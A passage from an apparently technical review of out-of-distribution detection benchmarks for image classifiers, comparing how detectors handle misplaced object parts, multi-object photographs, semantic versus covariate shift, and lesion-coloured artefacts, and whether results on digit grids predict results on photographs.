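The tap lowers both scores, but the misplaced handle lowers only CCS. CSS averages over the parts without regard to position, so it has the same weakness as the pooled scores for digit grids. Adding parts would not help with a rearranged object, because all its parts are present. Liu and colleagues treat the detection of each part as a coin flip and show that adding parts reduces false acceptances only if parts are more likely to be found in ID images than in OOD images.

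The paper's own example of a foreign part is the orange feathers on a blue grosbeak's wings. The bird otherwise looks much like an indigo bunting, a known class. A detector that used the whole image accepted the grosbeak as a bunting, but CoOD flagged it because of the wing.

A part-based detector can also succeed on bird species without checking how parts combine. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, AUROC was 0.754 with no parts, 0.958 with a single part called "body", and 0.966 with four parts. With one part there is no combination to check, so most of the gain must come from something else, perhaps from concentrating on the bird and blurring its surroundings.

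### Handles in impossible places

The first compositional test uses generated images, which Liu and colleagues call counterfactuals. They asked an image generator for "a surreal industrial design prototype" of an object with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. For the ID images, they used the same random seed and the same request, but with the part in its normal position. They then removed images in which the part looked substantially different or the object no longer made sense as a whole.

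The second test uses ordinary ImageNet photographs from ten groups of classes with similar parts, such as teapot and pitcher, or unicycle, tricycle, mountain bike and tandem. Each class serves in turn as ID, with the rest of its group as OOD.

The table gives AUROC and FPR95. MCM is the maximum softmax probability over CLIP's similarity scores between the image and the class names. CoOD-F is a faster version of CoOD that compares the whole image with the part names, so it doesn't locate the parts or score their arrangement.

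| Detector | Counterfactual images | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.545 / 95.5% | 0.688 / 78.0% |
| ViM | 0.763 / 55.4% | 0.556 / 89.3% |
| CoOD-F | 0.811 / 58.0% | 0.646 / 83.4% |
| CoOD | 0.942 / 46.4% | 0.754 / 66.7% |

CoOD's lead over MCM shrinks from 0.397 on the generated images to 0.066 on the photographs, partly because MCM does better on the photographs. A cup with its handle inside still matches the word "cup", so its MCM score gives little sign that the image is unusual. A pitcher, however, is a different object from a teapot and matches the word "teapot" less well.

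Most of the change comes from CoOD's own drop of 0.188. One explanation is that many of the ImageNet groups don't test arrangement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these groups mix composition with other differences, and their part lists show how. Desks and dining tables differ in their parts, since only desks have drawers. Soup bowls and mixing bowls have the same three parts (rim, bowl and base) in the same arrangement. A coffee mug is arguably a cup, in which case accepting it is hardly an error.

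Comparisons in which the arrangement doesn't really differ could explain the whole drop. If CoOD's AUROC is 0.942 when the arrangement differs and 0.5 when it doesn't, the average would be 0.754 with a differing arrangement in 57% of the comparisons. Alternatively, CoOD may be worse at judging arrangement in photographs. A real teapot may be partly hidden or seen from above, which makes its parts harder to locate and line up, while the generated cups come in closely matched pairs. Separate results for each group would help decide between these explanations. If the first is right, CoOD should do well on the groups whose layouts differ and poorly on the bowls.

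The counterfactual set may not test arrangement alone either. CoOD-F has no arrangement score, yet it reaches 0.811 there, and ViM, which doesn't use parts at all, reaches 0.763. CLIP's features for the whole image may capture some of the arrangement. The wall of the cup may also hide part of an inside handle, or the generator may leave visible flaws when prompted for something impossible. Liu and colleagues report no result on this set for CoOD without CCS, so we can't tell how much of the 0.942 comes from checking the arrangement.

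The set was also made to contain the kind of change that CCS measures, which is reasonable for a first test. The result shows that a detector can often identify a misplaced part when little else varies. Even then, a detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of the normal objects also accepts 46.4% of the impossible ones.

### Two known objects in one photograph

The familiar parts can also be whole objects. The BROAD benchmark includes CoComageNet, a set of images that each show at least two known classes. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that a detector should flag such images because no single label is correct. They give the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects but misses a knife because it labels a picture of a knife and a hat "hat".

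The images come from CoCo, a collection of photographs with object outlines marked. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found 17 CoCo classes whose names match ImageNet classes, including banana, laptop and zebra. They kept the photographs that contain at least two of these classes, ranked them by how much of the image the second-largest class occupies, and took the top 2,000. The ID images are ImageNet photographs of the same 17 classes.

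CoCo photographs differ from ImageNet photographs in other ways, such as angle, distance and brightness, and a detector could respond to those differences rather than to the number of objects. The control set, CoComageNet-mono, therefore contains 2,000 other CoCo photographs that each show only one of the 17 classes. If a detector flags CoComageNet because it comes from CoCo, it should flag the control set too. The table shows AUROCs for a vision transformer.

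| Detector score | Two or more known classes | One known class (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.719 | 0.532 |
| Energy | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Mahalanobis, first block of layers | 0.634 | 0.614 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.261 | 0.467 |

The control works as intended for the softmax score, which barely detects the differences that the two CoCo sets share, so those differences can't account for the 0.719. The Mahalanobis score from the first block does almost as well on the control as on the main set, so most of what it detects is unrelated to the second object. The version that averages over all layers was the best single detector of corrupted photographs, but here it scores most images with several objects as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs.

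Even the control's small departure from 0.5 may come mostly from a mismatch in what "kite" means, rather than from photographic style. In ImageNet a "kite" is a bird, and CoOD's part list gives it a beak and talons. CoCo's kites are probably the toys. The control contains at most 158 images of any class. If 158 of its 2,000 images were toy kites, a detector that flagged all of them and guessed on the rest would score 0.54.

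The two CoCo sets also differ in other ways. A control image can contain only one CoCo class besides people, while a CoComageNet image may contain chairs, bowls and cats as well as its two known classes. For most classes, the control also uses the photographs in which the object fills the largest share of the image, so its objects are likely to be larger and their surroundings less cluttered.

Suppose a photograph of a banana has logits (10, 4, 3) for banana, orange and laptop. If adding an orange only raised the second logit to 10, the maximum softmax probability would fall from 0.997 to 0.50, but the negative energy would rise from 10.003 to 10.69, so the image would appear more familiar by the energy score. In fact, the energy score detects photographs of familiar objects in new combinations about as well as the softmax score does. Their logits must therefore tend to be lower overall,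 perhaps because each object is smaller or has more clutter around it. A closer control would pair one known object with an equally large object from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

CoComageNet also doesn't require the combination to be new. Bananas and oranges may well appear together in ImageNet. The co-occurrence detector of Dai and colleagues would give a pairing recorded in training a higher score, but BROAD counts every pairing as OOD. A test of compositional novelty would compare common pairings with rare ones, such as a banana and a zebra. But a photograph of a banana with a zebra probably shows a zoo, so the detector might respond to the setting instead of the pairing.

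### What a researcher can hold fixed

A digit grid is built by a program, so the digit in each cell is known exactly. If a detector can distinguish a grid from a copy with two digits swapped, it must be using the arrangement, or at least the joins between cells.

In photographs, someone has to decide what counts as a part. This is difficult even in MVTec LOCO, a dataset of 3,644 images (*UniSLAD*, 2026) in which every picture of a product follows the same rules. Peng and colleagues found that their segmentation model divided a mix of banana chips and almonds into individual pieces, so they set a minimum and maximum part size for each product. Their system counts eight objects in a bag of two washers, two nuts and two screws because it treats the screw heads as separate parts. *PUAD* (2024) points out that some anomalies in the dataset also have no specific location, so the correct answer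 marks every area that could be at fault.

With CoOD, an error in locating parts can look like a fault in their arrangement. If Grad-CAM highlights a shadow instead of the handle, a normal cup gets a low CCS. Digit grids would let an experimenter test the arrangement score separately by supplying the true position of every part.

They might also expose a weakness in the score. If the left and right columns of a normal grid trade places, its rows read 3-2-1, 6-5-4 and 9-8-7. Unless the software rules out reflections, the map $M$ in CCS can include one that puts all nine cells back in line, so CCS would barely fall even though every row is in the wrong order. If only the 5 and the 7 trade places, no single map can line up all nine cells, so the score should drop.

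Generating photographs restores some of the missing control. Liu and colleagues used the words "surreal industrial design prototype" for normal and impossible objects alike, so both kinds should appear in similar surroundings. But changing a few words in a prompt can change the whole picture, even with the same random seed. Covering the object in every image and running the detector on what remains would be a simple check. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean that the backgrounds differ too.

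The closest match to a digit swap is a set of generated picture pairs in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). Each pair contains the same 16 square patches in two orders. One order shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. An image generator makes each pair by removing noise from both arrangements at once, so that every patch fits into both animals. The backgrounds are always grey.

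Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models and counted a pair as correct only if the model recognised both objects. Two vision transformers had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but the first, trained on labelled images, got 23.6% of the pairs right, while the second, SigLIP, trained on images with text, got 77.8%. BagNet, a network that processes only small regions at a time, stayed near chance, so the seams between patches don't reveal the answer.

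These are classification results, but they matter for detection because a detector can't use an arrangement that its network fails to represent. ImageNet accuracy would not reveal the difference between the two transformers. The pictures could also test detection, with wolves as a known class and elephants as an unknown one. A detector that scores each patch separately and pools the results would get an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it does on reordered digits. The pictures are imitation paintings, though, so a detector that succeeds on them would still need testing on photographs.

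## Separating semantic from covariate shift in photographs

The two-by-two table for digits crossed familiar and new classes with familiar and new appearances. To fill all four cells with photographs, a researcher needs a collection that already shows the same objects in several styles and labels each image by object and style.

DomainNet is such a collection, with 345 classes. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) split the classes into two halves, A and B, and trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of half A. Photographs of half B are a semantic shift, sketches of half A are a covariate shift, and sketches of half B are both. The study also used two other styles, infographics and quick line drawings. The table gives AUROCs, with held-out photographs of half A as the ID data.

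| OOD images | Shift | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | Semantic | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.536 | 0.698 |
| Sketches, known classes | Covariate | 0.755 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 0.845 |
| Sketches, new classes | Both | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.604 | 0.891 |
| Infographics, known classes | Covariate | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Infographics, new classes | Both | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.909 |
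| Quick drawings, known classes | Covariate | 0.788 | 0.964 | 0.674 | 0.969 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | Both | 0.805 | 0.969 | 0.661 | 0.974 |

DeConf-C is Hsu and colleagues' own detector. A classifier's confidence is conditional on the image showing a known class. Suppose an image has a probability of 0.1 of being ID, and a probability of 0.09 of being ID and showing a cat. The classifier's confidence in "cat" is then 0.09/0.1, or 0.9. DeConf-C therefore builds each logit as a ratio of two learned functions and uses only the numerator as its score, which is meant to behave like the 0.09.

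Hsu and colleagues conclude that semantic shift alone is the hardest to detect and that both shifts together are the easiest. The results for ODIN and DeConf-C clearly support this. But with the softmax score, new classes and sketches were almost equally hard to detect, and with the Mahalanobis score, new classes in infographics or quick drawings were no easier to detect than known classes in the same styles.

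The newer detectors also improved on only one kind of shift. Averaged over the three styles, DeConf-C beat the softmax score on known classes in a new style, 0.90 to 0.78, but did worse on new classes in photographs, 0.70 to 0.75. A benchmark whose OOD images differ in both class and style would have shown only an improvement.

Together, the two shifts also lower the softmax score less than their separate effects suggest. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.751 means new classes lower the score by 0.96 standard deviations, and 0.755 means sketching lowers it by 0.98. If these effects added up, the AUROC for sketches of new classes would be 0.914 instead of 0.818. Perhaps sketching already reduces the classifier's confidence so much that a new class can't reduce it much further.

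The design separates the two shifts but does not match their sizes. A quick drawing of a few lines may be a much larger change than a new kind of vehicle, so the ranking of difficulty may not hold for other styles and classes. Hsu and colleagues also split the classes by their number in the list, so a cup could be a known class and a mug a new one.

### Choosing new classes by hand

A benchmark for semantic shift needs genuinely new classes in images that look like the training images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), a different group from the one that built DIGITS, tried to meet both conditions in *ImageNet-OOD*. The ID data are the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are part of the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The OOD images come from the rest of ImageNet-21K, so the source and collection procedure stay the same, much as they do when ID and OOD digits are drawn from one pool.

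ImageNet-21K's other classes often contain known objects. Its labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so "frozen dessert" includes the known class "ice cream". An earlier OOD set counts "pastry dough" as new although "dough" is a known class. Other overlaps do not appear in the hierarchy. Nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, a known class, and people can rarely tell a viola from a violin unless they are side by side.

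Yang and colleagues removed these overlaps in four steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and everything above or below them in the hierarchy.
2. They removed every kind of organism, because WordNet classifies living things inconsistently. It does not place "cattle" under "herbivore", for example.
3. They removed classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and a cat is then just another animal.
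4. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes from the remainder by eye, and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. The AUROC was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, above 0.5 for blurred ImageNet photographs and below 0.5 for noisy ones. These results seem to be better evidence about the datasets than about the detectors. Like the Gaussian mixture that separated CIFAR-10 from other datasets, an untrained network can show that two sets of images differ in simple ways, and these networks showed no such difference between ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues instead see a fault in the detectors, since no image is ID for an untrained network.

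An untrained network can't detect every difference between the ID and OOD images, however. Removing all organisms left the OOD set with no animals, while ImageNet's known classes include hundreds of kinds of animal. If 40% of the ID images show animals, a detector that only recognises animals would reach an AUROC of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Repeating the test with only inanimate objects as the ID data would remove this advantage.

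### What the newer scores detect

Yang and colleagues compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROCs for eight of the scores. The ID data are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns of figures and ImageNet-R's artistic renditions of known classes in the last. The maximum logit score is the largest logit, with no softmax applied. Max-Cosine is also based on logits, and ASH sets most of the features to zero before computing the logits.

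| Score | OpenImage-O as OOD | ImageNet-OOD as OOD | ImageNet-OOD as OOD, renditions as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.363 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 |

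On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, ASH gains 0.055 over the softmax score. On ImageNet-OOD it loses 0.003, and no score gains more than 0.009. The paper's text gives the largest gain as 0.7 percentage points, which is the gain of the maximum logit. This agrees with the DomainNet result, where the newer detectors did better on new styles and worse on new classes.

The last column compares new objects in ordinary photographs with known objects in artistic renditions. Every score rates the new object as more familiar more often than not, though the softmax score comes closest to treating the two alike. DIGITS showed a more extreme version of the same failure, so the photographs support the direction of the digit result but not its size.

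The renditions in ImageNet-R may be further from ordinary photographs than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD are. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, using a network trained without labels on a separate collection. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC. For energy, ViM and ReAct (which clips unusually large features), the line for ImageNet-R had a significantly higher intercept, which is the predicted AUROC at distance zero. Few or no images are at that distance, so if the slopes differ, comparing the lines at a typical distance would be more convincing.

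A photograph of an ostrich also shows the effect. The classifier was almost 100% confident in its prediction, and every score ranked the image as more in-distribution than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, confidence was still 98%, and the softmax score ranked the image above 95.3% of the OOD images. But the energy score ranked it above only 83.7% of them, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%.

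They also found out where the small gain of the maximum logit comes from. If a classifier labels a share $a$ of the ID images correctly, the AUROC for new classes is

$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ compares correctly labelled ID images with the OOD images and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for mislabelled ones. In an invented example with $a = 0.75$, $A_{\text{right}} = 0.88$ and $A_{\text{wrong}} = 0.56$, the total is 0.80. Raising $A_{\text{wrong}}$ to 0.60 makes it 0.81, although the detector has only become more willing to accept wrong answers. The maximum logit improved in this way. It ranked the OOD images about where the softmax score did, but it ranked mislabelled ImageNet photographs as more familiar. When Yang and colleagues counted errors as images to flag, it lost to the softmax score by 0.841 to 0.869.

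### The same gain under a different aim

In a larger comparison, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found nearly the same numbers but drew a more favourable conclusion. They treat the two shifts as separate axes and want a detector to flag both. For example, a car's vision system trained on daytime images meets a semantic shift when it first encounters a bicycle and a covariate shift when night falls.

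The tests for semantic shift used unseen ImageNet-21K classes and held-out bird species, each in an easy and a hard version. The tests for covariate shift used corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and the Waterbirds pictures. With an ordinary ResNet-50, switching from the softmax score to the energy score left the average AUROC for semantic shift unchanged at 0.807. The switch raised the average for covariate shift from 0.755 to 0.781, and the AUROC on ImageNet-R from 0.805 to 0.870.

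Wang and colleagues consider this promising because they want a detector to flag renditions. Under Yang and colleagues' definition of new-class detection, the same extra sensitivity produces false alarms. The two studies agree on how the energy score behaves but differ on what a detector should flag, as the three labelling rules for coloured digits did.

One result reversed on larger photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, outlier exposure raised the maximum logit's average AUROC over six OOD sets from 0.944 to 0.986. With ImageNet, it lowered the AUROC for renditions from 0.867 to 0.805 or 0.820, depending on the training outliers. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success largely to overlap between the training outliers and the OOD test sets. They also found it hard to choose outliers that represent all the shifts that might occur with a large dataset.

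This design also doesn't control the sizes of the shifts. With the energy score, renditions (0.870) are easier to detect than the unseen ImageNet classes (0.798 for the easy ones), but corrupted photographs (0.681) are harder. Whether covariate shift is easier or harder to detect than semantic shift therefore depends here on the choice of dataset.

### Grading both shifts

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare deciding whether an image is OOD to the puzzle about a heap of sand. Just as no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap, no exact amount of difference turns an image from ID into OOD. For example, an African bush elephant is hardly new to a classifier that knows "African elephant". The paper's benchmark, IS-OOD, therefore sorts ImageNet-21K by degree of shift.

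To measure the two shifts separately, they start from CLIP's features for an image, a vector $f$ of length $l$. They rotate it with a matrix $W$ and cut the result in half:

$$f_{\text{sem}} = (fW)_{1:\,l/2}, \qquad f_{\text{cov}} = (fW)_{l/2+1:\,l}$$

They learn $W$ from text because captions are easy to edit and CLIP gives matching images and captions similar features. If two captions differ only in the object, training pulls their covariate halves together and pushes their semantic halves apart. If they differ only in the style, it does the reverse. The semantic shift of a test image is its distance to nearby ImageNet photographs in the semantic half, and the covariate shift is the same distance in the covariate half. Dividing each shift into eight levels gives a grid of 64 cells.

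Long and colleagues summarise each detector by its sensitivity, the average change in AUROC for each additional level. The table gives sensitivity in percentage points, with negative values where AUROC fell. The last two columns come from Syn-IS, a companion set of generated images with 5,000 images in each cell. It covers 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass.

| Detector | Photographs, semantic | Photographs, covariate | Generated, semantic | Generated, covariate |
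|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 5.59 | −1.95 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | −0.46 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | −1.98 | 2.71 | 2.91 |
| KNN | 6.64 | −2.18 | 3.30 | 1.71 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | −0.56 | 2.85 | −0.72 |
| ASH | 5.56 | −1.73 | 3.52 | 0.75 |

On photographs, semantic shift matters most for all six detectors. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style. Only 69 of its 11.6 million images combine the two lowest semantic levels with the two highest covariate levels. A familiar object in a very unfamiliar style, the case ImageNet-R tests, would fall in this group. In the generated images, where styles vary widely, the Mahalanobis score changes slightly more with one level of covariate shift than with one level of semantic shift.

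The effect of style also reverses as the change in style grows. Long and colleagues suggest that a modest change makes the object harder to recognise and so hides its novelty, while a drastic change itself looks OOD. The generated images add another confound, because a classifier can partly tell them from real photographs regardless of their content. Their levels also come from the prompts rather than the finished pictures, so an image ends up in the wrong cell when the generator doesn't follow part of its prompt.

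### One model as the measure

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" that can fairly judge the degree of each shift. A digit grid doesn't require one, but in photographs the separation between semantic and covariate shift is only as good as CLIP's features allow.

To test the separation, Long and colleagues classified images with each half of the features alone. The semantic half reached 67.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 70.1% for the full features, so it keeps most of the information about class. The covariate half reached 7.3%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, though they describe it as very little. They did not try to predict style from the semantic half, so it may still contain information about style.

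Such a leak could produce the negative numbers for photographs. Suppose the measured semantic shift is $m = s + 0.3c$, where $s$ is the true semantic shift and $c$ is the covariate shift. Among images with the same $m$, each extra unit of $c$ comes with 0.3 units less of $s$. A detector that responds only to $s$ would therefore seem to get worse as $c$ grows, at 0.3 times the rate at which it improves as $m$ grows. For the softmax score, KNN and ASH, the observed ratios are between 0.31 and 0.35. These ratios don't prove that a leak is the cause, but a leak is an alternative to Long and colleagues' explanation that style hides novelty.

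The measure may also favour detectors that resemble it. KNN and IS-OOD both rely on distances to nearby training images, though they use different features. KNN has the highest semantic sensitivity on photographs, but it had the lowest AUROC of the nine scores on ImageNet-OOD, where people chose the classes. These results don't contradict each other, because sensitivity and AUROC are different quantities, but they are a reason to repeat the grading with features from another network. If the levels changed substantially, they would reflect CLIP more than the images.

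Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm relies on low-level features that CLIP does not extract. If so, we can't tell from its low sensitivity on photographs whether it ignores shifts or responds to ones that the CLIP-based grading misses. Yang and colleagues' distances also depend on a single network, but they used those distances in only one of their tests.

Grading still has advantages over a yes-or-no label. It avoids the 26 hours of human judgement behind ImageNet-OOD and shows how much novelty a detector needs before it responds. It also changes how to interpret a low AUROC. IS-OOD counts every test image as OOD when computing AUROC, even an elephant whose class has a slightly different name, so a value near 0.5 at the lowest level may be correct. But a detector in use must accept or reject each image, so someone has to choose the level at which rejection begins. For some pairs the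 choice is clear without measurement, since a machine that reads postcodes should not accept a letter B as an unusual 8, however close their features are.

### Known and new classes in the same styles

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, return to discrete classes and control style differently. They divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, splitting closely related ones between the two sets, so that a dalmatian, for example, is ID and a Great Pyrenees is OOD. The resulting test of semantic shift, ImageNet-X, has 25,000 photographs in each set.

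ImageNet-FS-X adds newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs, and uses the same list of classes to divide them into ID and OOD. Earlier full-spectrum tests added new styles only to the ID side. In ImageNet-FS-X, both sides contain all the styles in similar numbers, so a detector that responds only to style should score about 0.5. Of these photograph benchmarks, this one is the most similar to drawing ID and OOD digits from one pool.

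All nine detectors use CLIP, and some were trained on a few labelled images. Every detector scored lower when the new styles were included, by 0.055 on average. NegPrompt, which learns prompts describing what the known classes are not, did best on both tests, though its score fell from 0.810 to 0.751. The detectors' ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.90). Noda and colleagues report that detectors trained on a few images lost more than the others, but the difference was small (0.059 against 0.053 on average), and CLIPN, which had no such training, lost the most.

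As with Efe and Temizel's product photographs, the fall in AUROC could come from worse discrimination within each style or from scores that shift with the style. Suppose that half of the images are photographs, half are in a new style, and the AUROC within each style is 0.75. If the new style lowers all scores by one standard deviation, the AUROC for the mixture is 0.73. Reducing it to 0.70 would take a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. Worse discrimination within styles therefore probably accounts for part of the fall, and a separate AUROC for each style would show whether it does.

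The classes are less evenly matched than the design suggests. Noda and colleagues group the 1,000 classes under 558 parent categories, so at least 116 categories contain only one class, which has no sibling on the other side of the split. CLIP was also trained on an enormous range of captioned images, so a Great Pyrenees is new only in that it is missing from the detector's list of known classes.

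Noda and colleagues applied the same design to pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, with new species as the semantic shift and new camera sites as the covariate shift. NegPrompt fell to 0.576, the lowest of the nine. On satellite images, where the covariate shift was the year, no detector exceeded 0.565. Without extra training, CLIP identified only 7.6% of the known animals at familiar sites. These low scores may therefore reflect poor classification of known classes more than a failure to detect new ones.

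### Detectors meant to flag every shift

Other recent work again counts restyled images as OOD. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend a 2025 conference paper with a benchmark of detectors that need no retraining. They describe the benchmark, which also uses BROAD, as the first comprehensive covariate-shift test of the detectors in OpenOOD, a standard software collection. Their own detector was the only one of the 21 to rank in the top three on every dataset and network.

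Like ReAct and ASH, their detector changes the features before computing a score. The theory behind it looks for a transformed feature $\tilde{Z}$ that separates ID from OOD images while discarding everything else about the original feature $Z$. It does this by minimising

$$-D_{\text{KL}} + \alpha\,\big[\,I(Z;\tilde{Z}) - \beta\, I(\tilde{Z};Y)\,\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the ID and OOD distributions of $\tilde{Z}$ are, $I$ is mutual information, and $Y$ records whether an image is ID or OOD. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

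In the theory, the best way to transform a feature depends on how OOD is defined. The transformed feature should keep information about style if $Y$ counts a sketch of a known dog as OOD, and discard it if $Y$ counts the sketch as ID. The best transformation also depends on what the OOD features look like. Mondal and colleagues find that clipping large values, as ReAct does, suits noisier OOD data, while removing small values suits OOD features with more extreme values. A detector's high rank across many datasets is useful to someone who wants to flag every kind of change, but it doesn't show whether the detector would notice a new class in a familiar style.

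### Artefacts that resemble what the classifier looks for

All these comparisons assume that a larger change is easier to detect. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found an exception. Detectors often pick up an unfamiliar object in a picture more easily if it looks like the part of the image that the classifier needs. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

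Their clearest evidence comes from chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and then added a small square covering 1% of each test image. As the square went from bright to dark, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell by an average of 6.3%. They then darkened the heart in the training images and trained new classifiers. The pattern reversed, and AUROC fell by 4.3% as the square went from dark to bright. The squares were the same in both experiments, so brightness alone can't explain the result. Darkening the heart also changed the overall brightness and contrast of the training images, but they adjusted the normalisation to the new data.

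They then tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, using a classifier that separates malignant from benign lesions. The OOD images contain ink marks or colour charts, and they sorted these images by whether the colour of the ink or chart resembles a lesion. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Averaged over ink and charts, 17 detectors based on hidden features lost 7.1 percentage points when the colour did not resemble a lesion, while 13 based on the classifier's output or final features lost 1.5. Missing the ink matters because purple marks lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ones by 9.

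Red and black charts might also differ in size, position or the clinic that used them. Anthony and colleagues therefore turned lesion-coloured charts black and gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion, keeping their texture. Averaged over the 17 feature-based detectors, the first change lowered AUROC by 5.4 points, but the second raised it by only 0.4. If recolouring itself lowers AUROC by the same amount in both directions, the effect of colour is half the sum, or 2.9 points. Colour therefore still has an effect on charts after this control, but a modest one. The average loss for ink was much larger, about 12 points, but the study had no recoloured version of the ink images.

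The industrial tests showed the same pattern but were very small. On photographs of metal nuts, KNN's AUROC fell from 0.710 for ink that resembled the metal to 0.369 for other ink, with only 16 OOD images in all. Anthony and colleagues also report each detector's results at its best setting for each kind of image. A real user couldn't choose settings that way, and doing so may make the differences between colours larger or smaller.

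Their explanation is that colour tends to change features along directions in which the training images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives those directions less weight when measuring distance. In the invented domino example, the same weighting helped to reveal a frog, because the photograph's feature hardly varied in training. So whether this weighting helps depends on the directions in which the new object moves the features.

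These results are consistent with the main lesson of the dominoes, that a detector's sensitivity depends on what the classifier learned for its task. The simple theory that a trained network ignores every direction in which its classes do not differ doesn't explain why sketches, renditions and ink all affect the scores. They presumably do so because they also disturb the features the classifier uses.

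Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the artefacts' colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colours during training was less reliable. It reduced KNN's gap on ink from about 16 to 13 points but slightly widened the gap for another detector, CoP. Anthony and colleagues found the five directions with colour charts and then tested them on ink, so the correction can work on an artefact that wasn't used to make it. But it requires examples of one artefact in several colours, and a hospital with such examples would already know some of what its detector would miss.

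## Whether detector results on digits predict results on photographs

A finding about detectors on digits can carry over to photographs in three ways. A failure transfers if detectors make the same kind of mistake on both. For example, the energy score rated notMNIST letters as more familiar than restyled digits, and new objects in photographs as more familiar than artistic renditions of known objects. A mechanism transfers if the mistakes also have the same cause. A ranking transfers if the detectors that do best on digits also do best on photographs.

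Anyone who uses digits to choose a detector for photographs needs the detectors to rank in the same order on both. Knowing that two detectors do badly on digits and photographs is not enough, because the better one on digits could still be the worse one on photographs.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other, and it averages 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose that five detectors get these invented AUROCs, where $d$ is the difference between a detector's two ranks:

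| Detector | Digits | Photographs | Rank on digits | Rank on photographs | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.74 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With $n = 5$ detectors, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{120} = 0.70$$

The formula uses only the ranks, so the correlation is 0.70 even though every detector does much worse on photographs. Even with this correlation, choosing the best detector on digits could be a serious mistake, since it comes third on photographs. Five detectors are also too few to establish much. If the photograph ranking were random, the correlation would still be 0.70 or higher 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders).

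### Generating OOD images from the training set

Most OOD tests pair existing datasets. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues instead generated OOD images from the training set. They used nearly the same method for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so their results offer a rare comparison between digits and photographs.

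The recipe uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image and a discriminator $D$ tries to tell generated images from real ones. To make near-OOD images, the generator minimises the average of

$$\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big) + \lambda_p\, d\big(x, G(z)\big) - \lambda_s\, I\big(G(z)\big)$$

The logarithm falls when the generator fools the discriminator. The distance $d$ compares the generated image with a training image $x$ in the feature layers of a separate network, so reducing it makes the two look alike. The term $I$ is the mutual information used in the Dirty-MNIST study, which measures disagreement among an ensemble of classifiers. Increasing it should push the image away from the known classes. The constants $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ set the balance among these terms.

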